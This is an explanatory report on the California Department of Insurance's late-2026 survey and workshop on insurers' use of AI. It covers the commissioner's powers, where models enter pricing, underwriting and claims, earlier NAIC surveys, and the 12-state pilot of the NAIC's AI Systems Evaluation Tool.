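# California's 2026 inquiry into how insurers use artificial intelligence

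## Who regulates insurers in California, and where insurers use AI

On 13 November 2026 the California Department of Insurance, the state agency that regulates insurers, announced that it would survey insurers about their use of artificial intelligence (AI) and hold a public workshop on the subject. The workshop is on 15 December, and responses to the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey (RUAI Survey) are due on 30 December. Insurers use computer models to price policies, decide whether to renew them and estimate what claims are worth, so a new rule could change what policyholders pay and what they receive after a loss. It is not yet clear whether there will be a new rule. The headline in the department's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) describes an effort "to establish consumer safeguards", but Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*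 (2026) reports that the department has so far committed only to finding out whether consumers need more safeguards.

### What the commissioner can do

US states do most insurance regulation, an arrangement that Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that each state may adopt. Its December 2023 model bulletin gives guidance on insurers' use of AI. The NAIC has also developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of four questionnaires for examining an insurer's AI. Twelve states have been trying out the tool this year, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the NAIC's overview of its AI work.

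California is one of 11 states that elect their insurance commissioner rather than appoint one, according to CalMatters' *What California's insurance commissioner does*. The office oversees home, car, life, health and workers' compensation insurance, among other lines. Ricardo Lara, who opened the AI inquiry, has been commissioner for eight years. Jane Kim takes over in January 2027, so acting on the inquiry will fall to her. She also plans to review Lara's reforms, according to Jergler (2026), *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*.

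The commissioner's most direct power is over prices. Insurers need the commissioner's consent to most property and casualty rates (chiefly for home and car insurance) before they use them, a requirement known as prior approval. The commissioner can also write regulations. For years insurers had complained that their California rates did not match the risk of wildfire. When bills to address this failed in the legislature, the governor ordered Lara to find a solution. In 2025 Lara brought in regulations that let insurers set rates using catastrophe models, which are programs that estimate future losses instead of projecting them from past ones. CalMatters expects premiums generally to rise as a result. The regulations also set a precedent for a California commissioner deciding what sort of model insurers may use to set prices.

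A third power is the market conduct examination, in which the regulator inspects an insurer's files and records to see how it treats customers. The department can take legal action over what it finds, but the process is slow. After investigating how State Farm handled claims from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it announced in May 2026 that the company had broken the law, including by paying some claims late and underpaying others. It proposed millions of dollars in fines and raised the possibility of suspending the company for a year. CalMatters reported that by September the department had not set a hearing date. The California Department of Insurance (2026) also lists among its duties licensing agents and brokers, checking that insurers can pay their claims, resolving complaints and prosecuting fraud.

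The department cannot rule on a dispute between a policyholder and an insurer over a particular claim. Amy Bach of the consumer group United Policyholders told CalMatters that the department "cannot stand in the shoes of a private attorney". The commissioner can review health insurance rates, but the power to block rate increases does not cover them.

### Which health coverage the department oversees

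Most states put all health insurance under one agency, according to United Policyholders' *State Agencies regulating HMOs and PPOs* (2026). California divides it between the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance, which has a much smaller share. The Department of Managed Health Care is part of the state's Health and Human Services Agency and does not answer to the insurance commissioner. It licenses health maintenance organizations, many preferred provider plans, and the managed care plans of Medi-Cal, the state's program for people on low incomes. The department's *2024 Annual Report* puts its share at 97% of enrollment in state-regulated commercial and public plans.

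*Sources of Health Insurance in California for 2027* (2026), from the California Health Benefits Review Program, projects that 12.9 million people will have state-regulated commercial coverage. About 400,000 of them (the sum of the relevant entries) will have policies under the Department of Insurance, nearly all through an employer. Another 5.4 million Californians will be in self-insured plans, where typically an employer pays the medical bills itself and hires a company to run the plan, and about 5.3 million will have Medicare without Medi-Cal. State health insurance law does not apply to either group.

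The department is asking how health insurers use AI to approve or refuse treatment, but it regulates only about 3% of the state's commercial health insurance market. A company regulated by both agencies may well use the same software for all its business, though the department has authority over only its own part. Car and home insurance are not divided between agencies, so the department's questions there cover the whole ordinary market.

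### One policy, from advertisement to claim

Following a car insurance policy through its life is the easiest way to see where insurers use AI. The tasks below come mostly from surveys of insurers that the NAIC published between December 2022 and May 2025. The surveys cover established uses well, but they are a poor guide to anything insurers have adopted in the past year.

Insurers' use of AI begins with marketing. To spend its advertising budget on people who are likely to buy, an insurer uses a predictive model, a formula or program that estimates an outcome from data about past cases. Here the outcome is a purchase, and the model's scores determine who sees an online advertisement or which existing customers get an offer. Insurers often buy the model from a third-party vendor, a company that sells them data, models or software. The NAIC holds that insurers remain responsible for complying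 with insurance law when they use AI.

Our driver sees the advertisement and asks for a quote. Rating means setting a price from characteristics of the customer or property, and the model estimates how much more or less than average this driver is likely to cost in claims. Insurers routinely charge people different prices, and the law allows this where the risks differ. It becomes unfair discrimination when no difference in risk justifies the difference in treatment, or when the insurer relies on a ground that the law forbids. Proxy discrimination is harder to spot because the insurer uses a permitted variable that stands in for membership of a protected group, as a postal code can stand in for race.

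Underwriting is the decision whether to offer or renew a policy, and on what terms. At a first application, it happens at nearly the same time as rating. At renewal, it can matter more than rating, because a customer whom the insurer drops is not offered a price at all. Car and home insurers told the NAIC that they use models to evaluate renewals and to help with inspections that verify what the customer declared. Life insurers use them to approve or deny applications and to sort applicants into risk classes. In some of these uses the model makes the decision, and in others it gives a recommendation or information to an employee who decides.

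If the driver later has an accident and files a claim with photographs of the car, an image model can assess the damage and help estimate the cost of repair. Another model may predict the claim's final cost to the insurer. A fraud detection model compares the claim with earlier ones and scores how suspicious it is. A high score is not a finding of fraud, but it usually sends the claim to an investigator, so an honest customer has to wait.

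Unlike car insurers, health insurers conduct utilization review, in which they check whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered. When this review happens before the treatment, it is called prior authorization. A model can compare the doctor's request with the insurer's criteria and either approve it or send it to a clinician. Health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and for adjudicating claims, which means working out what to pay once the bill arrives.

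### Rules, formulas, machine learning and language models

People in the industry may call any of these programs AI, or none of them. The programs work in quite different ways.

A hand-written rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "If the driver has had three accidents in three years, send the application to an underwriter." The computer only follows it. Anyone who can read the rule knows what it will do in every case.

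A generalized linear model is the standard statistical formula for pricing. An actuary chooses the characteristics that go into it, and a computer then works out from past claims how much weight each should have. In the form that insurers commonly use, the logarithm of the expected cost $\mu$ is a weighted sum of the characteristics:

$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product. Each characteristic multiplies a base price by a factor $e^{\beta}$, which actuaries call a relativity. In an invented example, the base price is $1,000, short driving experience has a relativity of 1.20, and low annual mileage has a relativity of 0.90. A new driver who seldom drives would pay 1,000 × 1.20 × 0.90 = $1,080. A regulator can list the relativities in a table and challenge any of them individually.

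In machine learning, a program derives rules from data instead of following rules written by hand. A common pricing method builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model can find combinations the actuary never thought of, such as mileage mattering a great deal for some drivers in some places and hardly at all for others. Mileage then no longer has a single relativity, because its effect depends on everything else about the driver, and reviewers have no one-page table to challenge.

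Large language models produce text, and insurers use them to answer customers, summarize documents and draft letters. The NAIC warns that they can generate information "that sounds accurate but is incorrect". They can also word the same answer differently on two occasions, whereas a pricing formula gives the same price for the same inputs every time. That difference is awkward for insurers' internal controls. Rosanes (2026), in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*, reports on exploratory research by MIT and the SOA, the actuaries' professional society, which found that controls designed for deterministic models were under strain from generative AI. An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, so that it can carry out a series of steps, such as looking up a policy, changing an address and sending a confirmation, without a person directing each one.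 (In insurance an agent is also a person who sells policies, which makes for some confusing sentences.)

The boundaries between these kinds are less firm than the descriptions suggest, and a regulator who asks insurers about "AI" has to decide what counts. The generalized linear model is hard to classify. The computer learns the model's weights from data, and many textbooks teach it as an elementary form of machine learning, but actuaries were using it long before anyone in the business talked about AI. Two insurers with identical pricing formulas could in good faith give opposite answers to the question "do you use AI in rating?" The NAIC describes AI as technology for tasks "that usually require human intelligence", which would not settle which insurer was right.

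AI is harder to define when insurers mix methods. An insurer can use machine learning to combine dozens of facts about a driver into one risk score, then enter the score as one more characteristic in an ordinary generalized linear model. Insurers told the NAIC that they use machine learning both for risk scoring and for determining relativities. A question about the final formula alone would miss the machine learning, because the formula looks conventional. But a very broad definition would cover too much, including every spreadsheet with a threshold in it. It is probably better to ask first which decisions about customers depend on a model of any kind, and then how the model works, because an overcharge from a simple formula costs the driver as much as one from a complicated program.

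### Assistants and agents in 2026

Insurers also use language models across the stages of a policy. In early November Tom Wilson, the chief executive of Allstate, told analysts that customers could expect a "personal agentic assistant" early in 2027. According to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026), the company has been developing the assistant for more than a year and is now testing the algorithms. It will draw on ALLIE, Allstate's own language-model system, and is for people who would rather not telephone an agent or use the website. A simpler program, Ask Allstate, already handles customers' inquiries. The new assistant is also meant to deal with assistants that customers may have from other companies, and Wilson described the firm as "marketing to machines and people".

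Allstate's planned assistant will also give customers context on what coverage they need. This is close to what a licensed human agent does, and it is unclear whether an insurer should report it under marketing, customer service or underwriting. If an insurer in Allstate's position describes only its working systems on 30 December, it will leave out the assistant it launches a few months later.

It is hard to say how many other insurers are at this point. In *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026), Chris Newman, chief executive of the insurance data services supplier ACORD Solutions Group, says insurers are only beginning to look toward AI agents. Many American companies have spent heavily on the systems that administer their policies and want to preserve that investment. Newman also warned against letting a "black box" make decisions that the insurer cannot justify to a regulator, and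 recommended verified data and a human in the loop. This is one executive's impression, and a supplier of data services has a reason to stress verified data, but the caution about old systems fits Allstate's modest start.

At least one other state, Connecticut, is acting before AI agents become common. It has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims. Insurers there would also need a way to halt AI actions that nobody authorized, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

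## The survey and the workshop: what is asked, of whom and by when

The department wants written answers from insurers by 30 December and comments from everyone else at an online workshop at 10 a.m. on 15 December. According to Insurance Journal, the department will use both to decide whether California needs more consumer safeguards, transparency standards or regulatory guidance. Guidance would be the mildest outcome because it normally explains duties insurers already have. The Oakdale Leader's *Effort focuses on safeguards for AI in insurance* (2026) describes the purpose more broadly as informing "future regulatory and policy considerations" that protect consumers "while supporting responsible innovation".

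### What the department wants insurers to describe

The survey covers how insurers deploy AI, how they govern it, the role of third-party vendors and how AI has affected operations. On deployment, a car insurer would presumably list the models it uses at each stage of a policy, from advertising to claims. Governance means how the company oversees those models, such as who approves a new one and who would notice if it started to go wrong.

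Vendors complicate both subjects. An insurer that buys a fraud score from another company may know what the score is for but not how the vendor calculates it. If asked about the method, the insurer's only honest answer would be that it does not know. That answer would still help the department count how many insurers rely on models they cannot explain.

"Operational impacts" is the vaguest phrase in the published description. It could mean time saved on claims, a smaller staff, or mistakes that employees had to correct. An insurer that reads the phrase narrowly could report only efficiency gains.

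All four subjects concern the insurer's own business, and none covers the effect on customers, so the department may not learn how many people paid more, lost their coverage or waited longer for a payment because of a model. The governance questions could reveal some of this if the department asks whether insurers test their models for unfair discrimination and what the tests found. Otherwise it will have to look elsewhere for the effects on policyholders, most obviously in complaints and market conduct examinations.

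The results will also depend on how the department defines AI, and published accounts of the survey do not include the definition. The department has used broad terms before. Its notice for a September 2022 workshop on the same subject referred to "Artificial Intelligence (AI), Machine Learning (ML) and other algorithmic tools", according to IIABCal (2022), a trade association of independent insurance agents and brokers. In an earlier survey of more than 50 property and casualty insurers, the department asked about "automated decision tools", which the law firm Locke Lord described as including big data as well as AI. "Algorithmic tools" clearly covers generalized linear models, which some insurers might leave out if the RUAI Survey asks only about "AI".

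### Who must answer

Published accounts do not establish which insurers are being asked to respond, whether they must, or which section of the Insurance Code the department is relying on. The accounts refer only to "insurers" and mention no minimum size or exempt lines of business. The earlier survey went only to property and casualty companies, so including life and health insurers would widen the inquiry considerably.

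The department's annual climate risk survey has much clearer terms. The California Department of Insurance's *Climate Risk Disclosure Survey Reporting Year 2025* (2026), a letter to insurers dated 7 July, requires a response from every company licensed in California that collected more than $100 million in direct written premium nationwide in 2025. Direct written premium is what a company charges on the policies it issues, before it pays other insurers to share the risk. Responses were due on 31 August. California runs the survey with regulators from 28 other states and territories, and a company that must report to one of them may respond there instead. More than 1,800 companies, representing over 86% of the US insurance market, responded for reporting year 2024.

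A similar threshold for the RUAI Survey would spare small insurers the work. It might also leave out the companies that depend most on vendors, because a small insurer is less likely to have the staff to build its own models.

The climate letter says that insurers "must respond" but cites no statute. By contrast, in its answers to insurers' questions about the California Insurance Diversity Survey, the California Department of Insurance bases the deadline of 1 July 2026 on section 927 of the Insurance Code and the sections that follow. The department says that survey is compulsory for insurers with at least $75 million in California premiums, and it planned to publish a list of the companies that had to report.

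A regulator can also use its power to examine companies to survey insurers about their AI. The NAIC (2025) surveyed health insurers under the market examination authorities of 16 states. California was not one of them, so it would need its own authority to make a survey compulsory.

An insurer breaks the law if it ignores a compulsory request, but not if it ignores a voluntary survey. Compulsory filings can also make a false answer riskier. On one routine survey form due in June 2026, the California Department of Insurance required a company officer to declare under penalty of perjury that the report was true, correct and complete. An officer who has to sign such a declaration has good reason to find out what the company's models do before describing them.

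If the RUAI Survey turns out to be voluntary, the department should be wary of treating the answers as representative of the whole market. Insurers with well-documented AI would probably be glad to describe it. Those with poor records, which a regulator most needs to hear from, would find the questions harder and have more reason to skip them.

A survey can also be only partly compulsory. In the climate survey, large insurers must submit a written report, but a separate set of yes-or-no questions is optional. Written reports let companies explain themselves, though comparing them takes a lot of work. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count but leave out nearly everything of interest about a model. The department could reasonably want both kinds of answer about AI.

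### Who will be able to read the answers

The department publishes insurers' climate responses on its website, including those from earlier years, so anyone can compare what a company wrote in different years. Individual responses to the earlier AI survey were confidential, although the department could publish combined figures that did not identify any company. Which arrangement applies to the RUAI Survey is unknown, but confidentiality seems more likely because the earlier AI survey is the closer precedent.

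One reasonable argument for keeping the answers private is that an insurer will describe its models in general terms and say as little as possible about their faults if it expects competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its response. It can be franker in a confidential response, particularly about a vendor whose contract forbids disclosure. But then nobody outside the department can check what it says. Statewide figures would not help a homeowner learn whether her insurer uses a model to decide which policies to renew, and a consumer group could not compare a company's answer with its own members' experience.

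Labeling a survey confidential may not keep the responses private. The California Public Records Act lets the public request documents that state agencies hold, unless an exemption applies. An insurer answering the RUAI Survey would want to know which exemption the department has in mind. If there is none, the insurer may unknowingly be giving answers that the public can request.

The department has been preparing another way to collect information about AI. On 27 October, less than three weeks before the survey announcement, Lara finalized a regulation on insurers' long-term solvency (their ability to keep paying claims). As proposed, it would require insurers to provide information on technology risks, including their use of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California proposes greater 'solvency' oversight of insurers; industry balks*. In a June news release on the regulation, the California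 Department of Insurance (2026) called "confidential financial oversight" of insurers one of its core functions.

Solvency reports serve a different purpose from the RUAI Survey. A model that overcharges some customers may not harm an insurer's finances and could even improve them, so the department could receive a reassuring solvency report about a model that treats customers badly.

### The workshop on 15 December

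The department has invited consumers, insurance companies, researchers, technology developers, academics, consumer advocates and anyone else who is interested to the workshop. Its themes are transparency, fairness, privacy, human oversight, accountability and insurers' responsibility for technology that vendors supply. Insurers can state in the survey what technology they buy and from whom, and workshop participants can debate who should be responsible when a purchased model makes a mistake.

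The themes are broad, so the discussion could easily stay general. The department's questions for the 2022 workshop, many of which IIABCal reproduced, were more specific. The department asked whether insurers should be allowed to use a tool that correctly predicts losses but harms a protected class of people. It also asked how insurers test for bias, how they tell customers the specific reasons for an adverse underwriting decision, and what consequences an insurer should face for using a discriminatory tool, beyond having to stop using it. Privacy, human oversight and vendors do not appear in IIABCal's list, so their prominence in 2026 may reflect newer concerns.

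The department was also more open about its goal in 2022, when it said it wanted to explore how insurers used these tools and ultimately adopt rules for "the responsible governance and use of those tools". Four years later, under the same commissioner, it is asking whether further safeguards are necessary. This is a reason not to assume that a workshop will soon lead to a regulation.

Taking part in a workshop is voluntary, and a comment there has less formal weight than people may expect. The California Department of Insurance's *Invitation to Prenotice Public Discussion on Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025) set out the terms for an online discussion in November 2025 about the solvency regulation, then a draft. Comments and the commenters' contact details would become part of the public record. The commissioner would consider the comments when deciding what to propose, but the department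 did not have to reply to them, and they would not count in a later formal rulemaking unless people submitted them again. The AI workshop may have different terms, so anyone planning to describe a medical claim or a family's finances there should check them first.

The solvency discussion was to last 90 minutes at most. If the AI workshop is the same length, each of its six themes will get about 15 minutes. Participants in the solvency discussion had a draft regulation, and the department asked them for specific comments on its text and for alternatives with an analysis of their economic impact. Published accounts of the AI workshop mention themes but no draft. Without a draft, it is harder to say what a particular rule would cost, though a newcomer can more easily raise a problem that the department has not thought of.

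The workshop may be most useful for gathering information that the survey seems likely to miss. A policyholder can describe how an insurer refused a renewal or delayed a claim, and a researcher can explain how to test for proxy discrimination. Neither account would show how common a problem is, but a specific complaint would give the department something to check in an insurer's files.

### The timetable

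The workshop comes 15 days before the survey deadline, so participants will not be able to discuss the results, but insurers will be able to hear their critics before finishing their answers. That could improve the answers if a company learns of a risk it had overlooked, or it could help the company prepare its defense.

Insurers have 47 days between the public announcement and the deadline. They had 55 days for the climate survey, which is annual, so a company can start from the previous year's response. A first inventory of AI may take longer, because marketing, pricing and claims departments often buy their own software and no one may have a complete list. Insurers could ask for another 30 days to complete the diversity survey. With a similar extension for the AI survey, some answers would arrive in late January, when Jane Kim will be commissioner.

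Lara would have little time to act on the answers even if every insurer met the deadline. According to Jergler, Kim claimed victory less than a week after the 3 November election, so when Lara announced the survey, he could already expect his successor to receive the results.

### Reactions so far

Insurers and consumer groups do not appear to have responded publicly to the survey by early December, and the California Department of Insurance had issued no further press release about it by 4 December. Insurers' and consumer groups' positions on earlier proposals give some idea of what they may tell the department at the workshop.

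Industry groups have mostly objected to the burden. After the 2022 workshop, IIABCal's general counsel, Steve Young, thought it highly likely that the department would propose new disclosure and training requirements. He said the association would check that neither the department nor insurers tried to impose "undue compliance burdens" on agents and brokers. Insurers' own worry is slightly different, since they can meet a disclosure rule by passing the paperwork to the agent who sells the policy. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups also heavily criticized the NAIC's plan to pilot its AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues reported in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that California later joined the pilot. Companies that took part may well ask why the department needs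 a separate survey so soon afterward.

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, has raised a more basic objection. In *Californians Need Protection Against Insurance Industry's Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms*, an undated statement for an earlier meeting with the commissioner, the group called insurers' use of algorithms to set premiums and decide who can get coverage "a serious threat to Californians and a violation of California law". The group relied on Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that introduced prior approval and a public process for setting rates.

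If Consumer Watchdog is right about the law, the department could act against the algorithms without waiting for new safeguards. The group's claim is very broad, however, since the department approves rates that depend on computer formulas. The claim is stronger against a model whose workings an insurer will not disclose, because the public cannot examine how it calculates prices. The survey could help identify such models if the department asks insurers which models they have never included in a rate filing.

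## What earlier questionnaires found, and what such questionnaires can show

The answers to the department's earlier survey of more than 50 property and casualty insurers appear never to have become public. The questions covered rating, underwriting, claims handling, fraud detection, marketing and loss prevention. The law firm Locke Lord described the survey in an undated account. The firm merged into Troutman Pepper Locke at the start of 2025, so the survey must be older than that, but its exact year is uncertain. Locke Lord thought pooled results might one day appear in a Statement of Reasons, which a California agency writes to justify a proposed regulation. The department could still use them that way. Comparing them with the answers due on 30 December would show how much car and home insurers' use of models had grown, provided both questionnaires defined a model in the same way.

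### Four national surveys

The NAIC has published far more. Groups of states surveyed car insurers first, then home and life insurers, and finally health insurers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) compares the main results.

| Insurers | Results published | Use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it | Generalized linear models counted as AI |
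|---|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2023 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 92% | Yes |

All four percentages include companies that only planned to explore AI, so none of them measures use. They are also hard to compare. If the states had counted generalized linear models in the car survey, the result would presumably have been close to 100%, because those formulas are the standard way to price a car policy. Life insurers had the lowest figure even under the broader definition, so they were probably behind the others in 2023. The definition may have mattered less for health insurers, since 68 of the 76 companies selling individual major medical plans said that generalized linear models figured in less than a quarter of their business. But the health survey came more than a year after the life survey, which may explain some of the gap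 between 58% and 92%.

People quote two figures for health insurers' use of AI, 92% and 84%. The 92% is 86 of the 93 companies that answered, including those still planning or exploring its use. The 84% usually refers to companies already using AI, which would be about 78 of the 93. Nearly 92% of the companies also said they had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's, a separate finding that is easy to confuse with the first.

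The 93 companies were mostly large. A company had to answer if it did business in one of the 16 states that requested the survey and had earned more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023. A company with a significant market share in one of those states also had to answer. If California was not among the 16, the survey would not have covered a health insurer that operates only there.

### What the health insurers reported

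The health survey had the most detailed questions. Humphreys ranks ten areas of the business by the percentage of AI uses already "in production", or working use. Strategic operations, which include contracts with doctors and hospitals, came first at 79%. Fraud detection, sales and marketing, and utilization and quality management were each at 70%, claims adjudication was at 62%, and prior authorization was at 29%. In the individual market, 52 companies reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and nine for denying them, although these counts seem to include companies that were still planning or experimenting.

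No company had put a model into production to calculate the factors that go into a premium, and most of those interested were still doing research. The 37% reported for pricing and plan design must therefore come from other work in that category. Someone who saw only the table could easily conclude that health insurers were already pricing with AI.

The companies said they had built 55% of their models in-house with components from vendors, and 10% entirely on their own. Sixty-three companies said they checked the outcomes of their algorithms for bias, and 21 said they did not. But only 32 said they used statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race, which insurers often do not record. At least 31 companies must therefore test for bias without inferring such characteristics. Some may already have the information from medical or enrollment records, and others may be testing for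 something else. The yes-or-no answers do not show how thorough the tests were.

The governance answers have a similar weakness. Nearly 92% of companies claimed to have principles like the NAIC's, which cover informing customers, but between 57% and 63%, depending on the area of business, said they had adopted practices for telling customers what data they use and how to appeal. A company can evidently adopt principles before it does everything in them.

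These surveys are now dated, and the newer evidence consists of impressions instead of percentages. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurers, spoke to the NAIC working group on big data and AI. According to the meeting minutes (NAIC, 2026), he said insurers used generative AI more widely than AI agents, which were mostly in early pilots. Most of the agents he saw did low-stakes work such as answering common questions or helping with research. He said underwriters typically used AI to turn documents into structured data, and claims departments used it to write summaries for adjusters. If the RUAI Survey produces statewide counts of these uses, they will be more current than those in the four NAIC surveys.

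### The AI Systems Evaluation Tool, exhibit by exhibit

The surveys describe whole markets, but a regulator can use the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to look into one company, during an examination or separately. The NAIC has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Regulators may use as much or as little of it as they like, and it is not a certification, a rating system or a law. Version 5.0, from the end of August, has four exhibits.

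Suppose a home insurer buys a model that scores roof condition from aerial photographs, and its underwriters look at the score when deciding whether to renew a policy.

Exhibit A measures how much an insurer uses AI. The insurer fills in a table with a row for each area of its business, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud. In each row it enters how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that materially affect its finances, with separate columns for generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and everything else. The roof model adds one to the underwriting row. The regulator can also request a full inventory with the company's estimate of each model's inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards). The regulator can stop there if the inventory and counts reveal little of concern.

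Exhibit B covers governance, and regulators can choose between a narrative and a checklist. The checklist has 16 matters, including employee training and complaints that arise from AI, and the company gives the document and page number where its AI program deals with each. The narrative version has more searching questions, such as whether a human takes part in the decision, how the company finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. For example, the roof insurer would have to explain what happens when a homeowner says the photograph shows the neighbor's roof.

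In Exhibit C the company describes its high-risk models one by one. It must explain who built each model, whether the company can modify it, what its known limits are and when it was last tested. The company also classifies the model's role as "automates" if no human intervenes, "augments" if the model suggests an answer to the person deciding, or "supports" if it supplies information without suggesting a decision. The company must also report any official action against it over the model.

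Exhibit C's main weakness is that the company sets the criteria for high risk. If the insurer rates the roof model as moderate risk because an underwriter signs every nonrenewal, it may never have to fill in an Exhibit C for that model. A regulator can catch this by comparing the model inventory with the company's explanation of how it rates risk, but only after asking for both.

Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, from weather and past losses to race, income, social media activity and voice analysis, with room for others. For each kind its models use, the company explains how and states whether the data came from its own records or a vendor. The roof insurer would enter aerial imagery and the vendor's name. The regulator would then know which data to look into, but not whether the photographs were up to date or whether the model mistook solar panels for damage.

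### The 12-state pilot

The pilot began on 2 March 2026 and was to run through September. California was the last to join, after Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to Lawson and colleagues, the states planned to concentrate on insurers based in their own state and to give low-risk back-office systems less attention.

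Some states added the pilot's exhibits to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. NAIC (2026) papers for a July meeting show that some states had not yet sent any questions because they were waiting for an examination to begin. Hilton reported in December 2025 that ten companies would take part. Even if the number rose as more states joined, a pilot this small is better for finding badly worded questions than for learning about the market. California does not appear to have published what it asked or what it learned.

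The main dispute over the pilot's scope was whether to include generalized linear models. The American Council of Life Insurers, whose members hold 93% of the US life insurance industry's assets, wanted regulators to leave them out. In a July letter that the NAIC published, it argued that these formulas are transparent, that companies already have ways to govern them and that regulators may already review them in rate filings. It also cited the European insurance regulator, which had concluded that the risks come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the model's structure. That conclusion supports the council's case less than it seems to, because if the risks come from how a company uses a formula, a questionnaire about governance is a good place to ask about it.

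Regulators kept the formulas in version 5.0, which treats generalized linear models as a form of machine learning and warns that they are "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination". Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, published on 17 September, probably refers to this change. It is an expansion for any insurer that had never thought of its pricing formula as AI. It also largely prevents two insurers from giving different answers about the same formula, since each now has a column for it. The department could adopt the same solution in the RUAI Survey with almost no extra work.

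The NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment on the tool and hoped to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting in Dallas. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) lists public discussions on 8 October and 2 November, followed by a one-hour session in Dallas on 16 November, three days after the department announced its survey. It is unclear whether the working group adopted the tool at that session. Even if it did, California would not have to use the tool, because the exhibits are optional.

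### How the questions compare with the RUAI Survey

The four topics that Insurance Journal lists for the RUAI Survey all have some counterpart in the tool.

| RUAI Survey topic | Closest questions in version 5.0 of the tool |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Number of systems and models in each area of business (Exhibit A) |
| Governance | Written AI program, role of the board, testing and complaints (Exhibit B) |
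| Third-party vendors | Oversight of vendors (B), who built each model (C), who supplied the data (D) |
| Operational impacts | Errors and staff reductions (B), models with a material financial effect (A) |

The survey's published topics match the tool least closely on operational impacts. In the tool, regulators define a financial effect by its size and ask directly about errors, which makes it harder for a company to describe only its savings. The published topics also include no obvious counterpart to Exhibit D's list of data types. The questionnaire itself may well include data questions under deployment or vendors. If it doesn't, the department could learn that an insurer uses a model in underwriting without learning that the model relies on applicants' education or income.

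Reusing Exhibit A would have let the department compare California insurers with those in other states, and companies from the pilot could have updated their earlier answers. A wider survey still has its own purpose because the pilot covered few companies. The pilot's plan, published by the NAIC (2026), also left states free to take other regulatory action on AI.

### Insurers' objections and regulators' replies

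Trade groups for life, health, property and casualty, mutual and reinsurance companies objected to the pilot in a joint letter of 5 December 2025. They complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no fixed duration, and that a company could apparently be penalized for whatever regulators found. They wanted companies to be able to volunteer and regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool. At a meeting that week, Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, said regulators would learn from the pilot and consider refinements afterward, and regulators did set an end date for it.

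Penalties are a harder question, because a regulator can hardly be expected to ignore lawbreaking just because a pilot revealed it. But companies that fear penalties will have lawyers go over every answer. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*, a guide for insurers, called the pilot in part "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what regulators examine later.

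Much of the argument about burden was over how many systems companies would have to describe. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted regulators to concentrate on potentially high-risk systems, such as those that act without human involvement, according to NAIC minutes from December 2025. The life insurers' council went further and wanted Exhibit D removed, arguing that filling it in by hand took a great deal of work and gave regulators little of value. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, said in February that the scope would start broad so that states could collect as much information as possible, and that they would narrow it later.

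Version 5.0 included some of that narrowing. The life insurers had asked regulators to remove the row on legal and compliance software from Exhibit A, and to remove or limit the row on services for insurance agents. Neither row is in the new version. The catch-all category for other business areas now closely follows the council's proposed wording. The industry did not get the two changes that would have cut the most work, which concerned Exhibit D and the formulas. Exhibit D remains, although regulators may adapt its list of data to the type of insurance.

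Companies also worried about answering the same questions for several states. Under version 5.0, an insurer can point to an answer it has already given to any state insurance department. The regulator may accept that answer if it is still current, but does not have to. A company that operates in 12 states could still face 12 requests, though it would have grounds to object to the repetition.

On confidentiality, the NAIC replied that each state would protect the answers under its own law and should cite the relevant statutes when it requests information. This assurance is limited because the NAIC cannot add protection that a state's law lacks. An insurer worried about disclosure would have to check the law of every state that sent it a questionnaire.

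Regulators also stated that their questions about AI programs did not create new requirements, which is legally true. But a company that has to give the page number of its policy on AI complaints, and has no such policy, will probably write one. Insurers can fairly call this pressure, though for regulators it may be one of the questionnaire's more useful effects. Insurers that receive the RUAI Survey may respond in the same way.

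### What insurers' answers cannot establish

When Imsirovic asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Ommen asked whether companies were putting such procedures in writing, and Imsirovic replied that he mostly heard about them in conversation and had not seen much documentation. An insurer could truthfully report a human in the loop in the RUAI Survey whether its employees study each case for ten minutes or approve 300 an hour.

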